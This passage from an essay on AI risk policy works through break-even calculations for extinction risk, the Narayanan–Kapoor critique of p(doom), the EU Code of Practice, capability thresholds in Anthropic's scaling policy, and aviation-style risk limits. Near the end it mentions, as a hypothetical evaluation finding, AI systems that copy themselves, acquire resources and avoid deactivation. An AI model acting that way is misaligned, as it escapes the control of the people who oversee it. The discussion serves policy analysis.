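Precision matters only near the break-even point. With the original loss, the concerned group would make the same decision if its estimate fell from 20% to 5%, but the skeptics would reverse their decision if their estimate rose from 0.12% to 0.25%.

The next table varies the cost and keeps the loss at 1,000. The last column shows how much weight the concerned group's estimate must get for a weighted average of the two groups' estimates to reach the break-even risk.

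| Cost | Break-even risk | Skeptics (0.12%) | Concerned (20%) | Weight needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | Act | Act | None |
| 1 | 0.2% | Don't act | Act | 0.4% |
| 10 | 2% | Don't act | Act | 9.5% |
| 60 | 12% | Don't act | Act | 60% |
| 150 | 30% | Don't act | Don't act | No weight is enough |

An official should therefore adopt the measure that costs 1 unit if she thinks the concerned group has at least a one-in-250 chance of being right. She should adopt the measure that costs 60 only if she thinks the group is more likely right than wrong. A cheap reporting rule requires much less confidence in the same estimate than a halt to AI development does.

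Narayanan and Kapoor warn that this reasoning can turn into Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of an infinite reward outweighs anything they give up. Someone who counts all the people who might ever live could put the loss from extinction at a billion units instead of 1,000. Even the measure that costs 60 would then break even at a probability of 0.000012%, which is below the 0.00002% that David Thorstad gave for Carlsmith's argument. At that point the answer depends on the value placed on future people, and better forecasts would not change it. But small probabilities can still matter. As one of the newsletter's readers noted, nobody would accept a one-in-10,000 chance of failure in a critical part of a nuclear power plant.

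### Who has to prove what

Narayanan and Kapoor give several reasons why estimates of AI risk may be too high. People who expect AI to change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, a high p(doom) can show commitment to AI safety, and many forecasters belong to communities that already worry about existential risk. The essay leaves aside the reasons why estimates may be too low, on the grounds that the people using high estimates to argue for limits on freedom bear the burden of proof.

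A restriction immediately burdens identifiable people, while its benefit depends on a disputed forecast. But if the concerned group is right, unrestricted development also exposes people to a danger they never agreed to, and they could reasonably reject the belief that it is negligible. The companies that build AI also have a financial reason to underestimate the danger.

A burden of proof is a rule about how to act on an estimate, so it gives officials no reason to correct the estimate for mistakes in only one direction. They could apply the burden openly by requiring a restriction's expected benefit to be, say, five times its cost, which would raise the break-even point in the example from 0.2% to 1%. The required multiple could be smaller for a duty to publish test results than for a ban, and the public could debate it without also debating superintelligence.

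### What the calculation leaves out

The example assumes that the measure halves the loss. If the measure removed only 0.4% of the loss, the break-even point would be 25%, and even the concerned group should oppose it. The participants in the debate estimated the risk, but this decision depends just as much on how well the measure works.

Side effects can also undo an agreement. If the measure delays medical research worth 2 units, its total cost is 3. Both groups favoured the measure under the larger loss of 2,000, but the added cost raises the break-even point from 0.1% to 0.3%, and the skeptics no longer support it. If a restriction makes catastrophe more likely, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, it isn't worth adopting at any level of risk.

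Adding up costs also obscures who bears them. The same total could be a trivial charge on every user of AI or the closure of a few small firms that publish open models. Estimating the size of the loss also involves moral judgements, such as whether a comfortable future under AI systems that nobody can overrule is as bad as extinction.

One reader of AI as Normal Technology pointed out that p(doom) usually includes the forecaster's guess about what governments will do. Suppose a forecaster thinks the risk is 4% without a certain law and 2% with it, and is 90% sure that the law will pass. Her overall estimate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 4% = 2.2%. An official who reads "2.2%" and knows that the law halves the risk would conclude that it removes 1.1 percentage points, when the forecaster thinks it removes 2. An official could even decide that a law is unnecessary because forecasters call the risk low,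 when their estimates are low because they are certain the law will pass.

Officials can compare two specific policies without imagining a world that has no AI safety work. They need the risk under each policy, and forecasters can give both figures if asked. One reader therefore went too far in concluding that the probabilistic approach is useless for AI. The reader argued that nobody can define a world without safety work, because companies make their products more controllable as a normal part of development.

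### What the EU and developers require

Using words instead of numbers doesn't avoid these difficulties. Another reader of the newsletter observed that "extremely unlikely" can mean anything from 2% to 0.0001%. In the example, 2% is ten times the break-even point and 0.0001% is one two-thousandth of it. If a developer describes a danger as "low" or "very low" in a risk report without defining the terms, an official can't tell whether the measure is worth its cost.

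European rules nevertheless accept such ratings. The EU's AI Act requires companies that make the most advanced general-purpose AI models to assess and reduce systemic risks, including cyberattacks, biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. They can comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice or by other appropriate means. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission's enforcement begins on August 2, 2026.

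The Code, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires developers to estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk. They can give these estimates in numbers, words or both. The examples include a single word such as "moderate" or "critical", a pair of ratings such as "unlikely" and "high", and ranges of percentages and euros. Two developers could therefore both comply while giving estimates that nobody can compare.

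The Code also relies less on risk thresholds than some summaries suggest. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), for example, describes one of the Code's measures as requiring clear and measurable thresholds for acceptable systemic risk. In the final text, developers must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, and may add risk estimates to them. At least one tier must be beyond the model's current abilities, so companies have to decide which capabilities would be unacceptable before they have built them, as AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* points out.

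Developers must then leave a safety margin for uncertainty. The Code's examples of what the margin should allow for include how accurate similar assessments have been in the past and the possibility that tests fail to bring out a model's abilities. A company that keeps a record of its earlier estimates would have some evidence for how large the margin should be.

The most testable requirement is that developers estimate, for each risk with tiers, when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached. They must explain their assumptions, and can give a range of dates or a probability distribution. They can also draw on surveys and joint forecasts. Others could score many of these estimates within a few years.

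Narayanan and Kapoor support forecasts of milestones if the milestones are meaningful. They agreed with Metaculus users who gave a 96% chance to "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but the question defined parity by performance in graduate exams, which they thought too weak a test to matter for policy. A capability tier could also be defined by too weak a test.

Developers' policies have mostly used capability thresholds, as SaferAI notes in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. For example, the 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model if its capabilities were far enough below a threshold, or if they had passed it and the required safeguards were in place. Neither condition included a probability of harm.

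An advantage of sorting models into tiers by capability is that companies can test capabilities before release. But two equally capable models would be in the same tier even if one developer gave access only to a hundred vetted laboratories and the other let anyone download its model, although the second model is likely to do more harm.

Any threshold that triggers burdensome requirements gives a company a reason to report that it is below the threshold. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that this was one justification for rewriting the policy in 2026. Under the old version, declaring that a model had reached a higher threshold would have triggered very burdensome safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it. A limit on estimated risk would create the same incentive, and probably a stronger one, because a probability is easier to argue down than a test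 score.

Outside review is one remedy. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July 8, has rules for published Risk Reports and external reviews of them. Anthropic says its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors, has been able to request such reviews since April and must approve the reviewers.

### One failure in a billion hours

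SaferAI wants quantitative models that would let regulators set limits on risk itself, and cites aviation as a precedent. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight.

Regulators derived this limit from the accident record. Serious accidents had been happening about once per million flight hours, and aircraft systems had caused about a tenth of them, or one per ten million hours. Regulators then arbitrarily assumed that about a hundred kinds of system failure could cause such an accident, and divided this rate equally among them.

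To show with 95% confidence that an aircraft failure happens less than once in a billion hours, a manufacturer would need about three billion hours of testing without one. Nobody tests for that long, so engineers work from the failure rates of parts. If two independent hydraulic systems each fail once in 50,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 2.5 billion hours. The engineers also have to look for anything that could disable both systems at once, because the calculation is valid only if the systems fail independently.

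A similar limit for AI might be a one-in-a-million chance per year that a model causes a catastrophe. To derive and check it in the same way, regulators would need a record of past catastrophes, a fairly complete list of the ways a model could cause one, and components whose failure rates stay the same after testing. They have some of this for cybercrime but almost none for loss of control. SaferAI mentions biological weapons as an exception to the general shortage of data on harm from AI, since the lack of attacks in recent years puts an upper bound on the risk. But twenty years without an attack would show with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 15% a year, and a more capable AI model could raise that rate.

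### What to tell officials

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which summarises research for governments, rates likelihood and confidence separately. Its likelihood terms have fixed meanings, so "likely" means a probability of at least 66% and "exceptionally unlikely" means at most 1%. Its confidence ratings, from very low to very high, depend on the quality of the evidence and how consistent it is. A report on AI risk could rate the two separately as well, but the panel's likelihood terms are too coarse for it. Probabilities of 0.12% and 0.9% are both "exceptionally unlikely", but the measure that costs 1 unit is worth taking only at 0.9%.

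Narayanan and Kapoor cite a related proposal by Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser, who divide confidence into three parts: how sound the evidence is, how widely reasonable opinions differ, and how much new information could change the estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor think the evidence behind estimates of AI risk is weak and that reasonable opinions differ widely. The third part can help an official decide when to act. If test results due in six months could move an estimate across the break-even point, the official may do better to wait, provided that the delay does little harm and the measure would still work.

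Officials should also know about the modeller's choices. In a sensitivity analysis, a modeller changes the inputs to see which ones affect the result. Sensitivity auditing also examines how people make and use the model. An auditor asks who chose the question, which assumptions are unstated, who benefits from the answer, and whether anyone has exaggerated or played down the uncertainty.

For the measure that costs 1 unit, a report that followed this advice might contain these points:

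- The event is human extinction, or a collapse of the world's economy or population lasting at least a million years, caused by AI before 2100. It doesn't include a future in which a large population survives under AI control.
- Eleven skeptics gave a median probability of 0.12%, and eleven concerned participants gave 20%. The organisers chose people who disagreed, so an average would not represent experts in general. Nobody asked them to assume that governments would or wouldn't adopt this measure.
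- Confidence in both figures is low. There is no record of similar events, and eight weeks of debate changed few minds.
- The measure is worth its cost if the risk is above 0.2%. This assumes that it halves the loss, which nobody has tested. Delays to medical research could raise the break-even point to 0.6%.
- The costs would fall mainly on small developers, who had no part in the analysis.
- The median skeptic would raise their estimate to 1% if evaluators found that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation.

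The last point may be the most useful for an official, and the EU Code already contains a version of it. Developers must describe the foreseeable conditions under which their case for releasing a model would no longer hold. Answering the question about self-copying AI would probably do little to close the gap between the two groups, but a positive finding would put both medians above 0.2%. The groups could then agree on the measure while still disagreeing about the risk.
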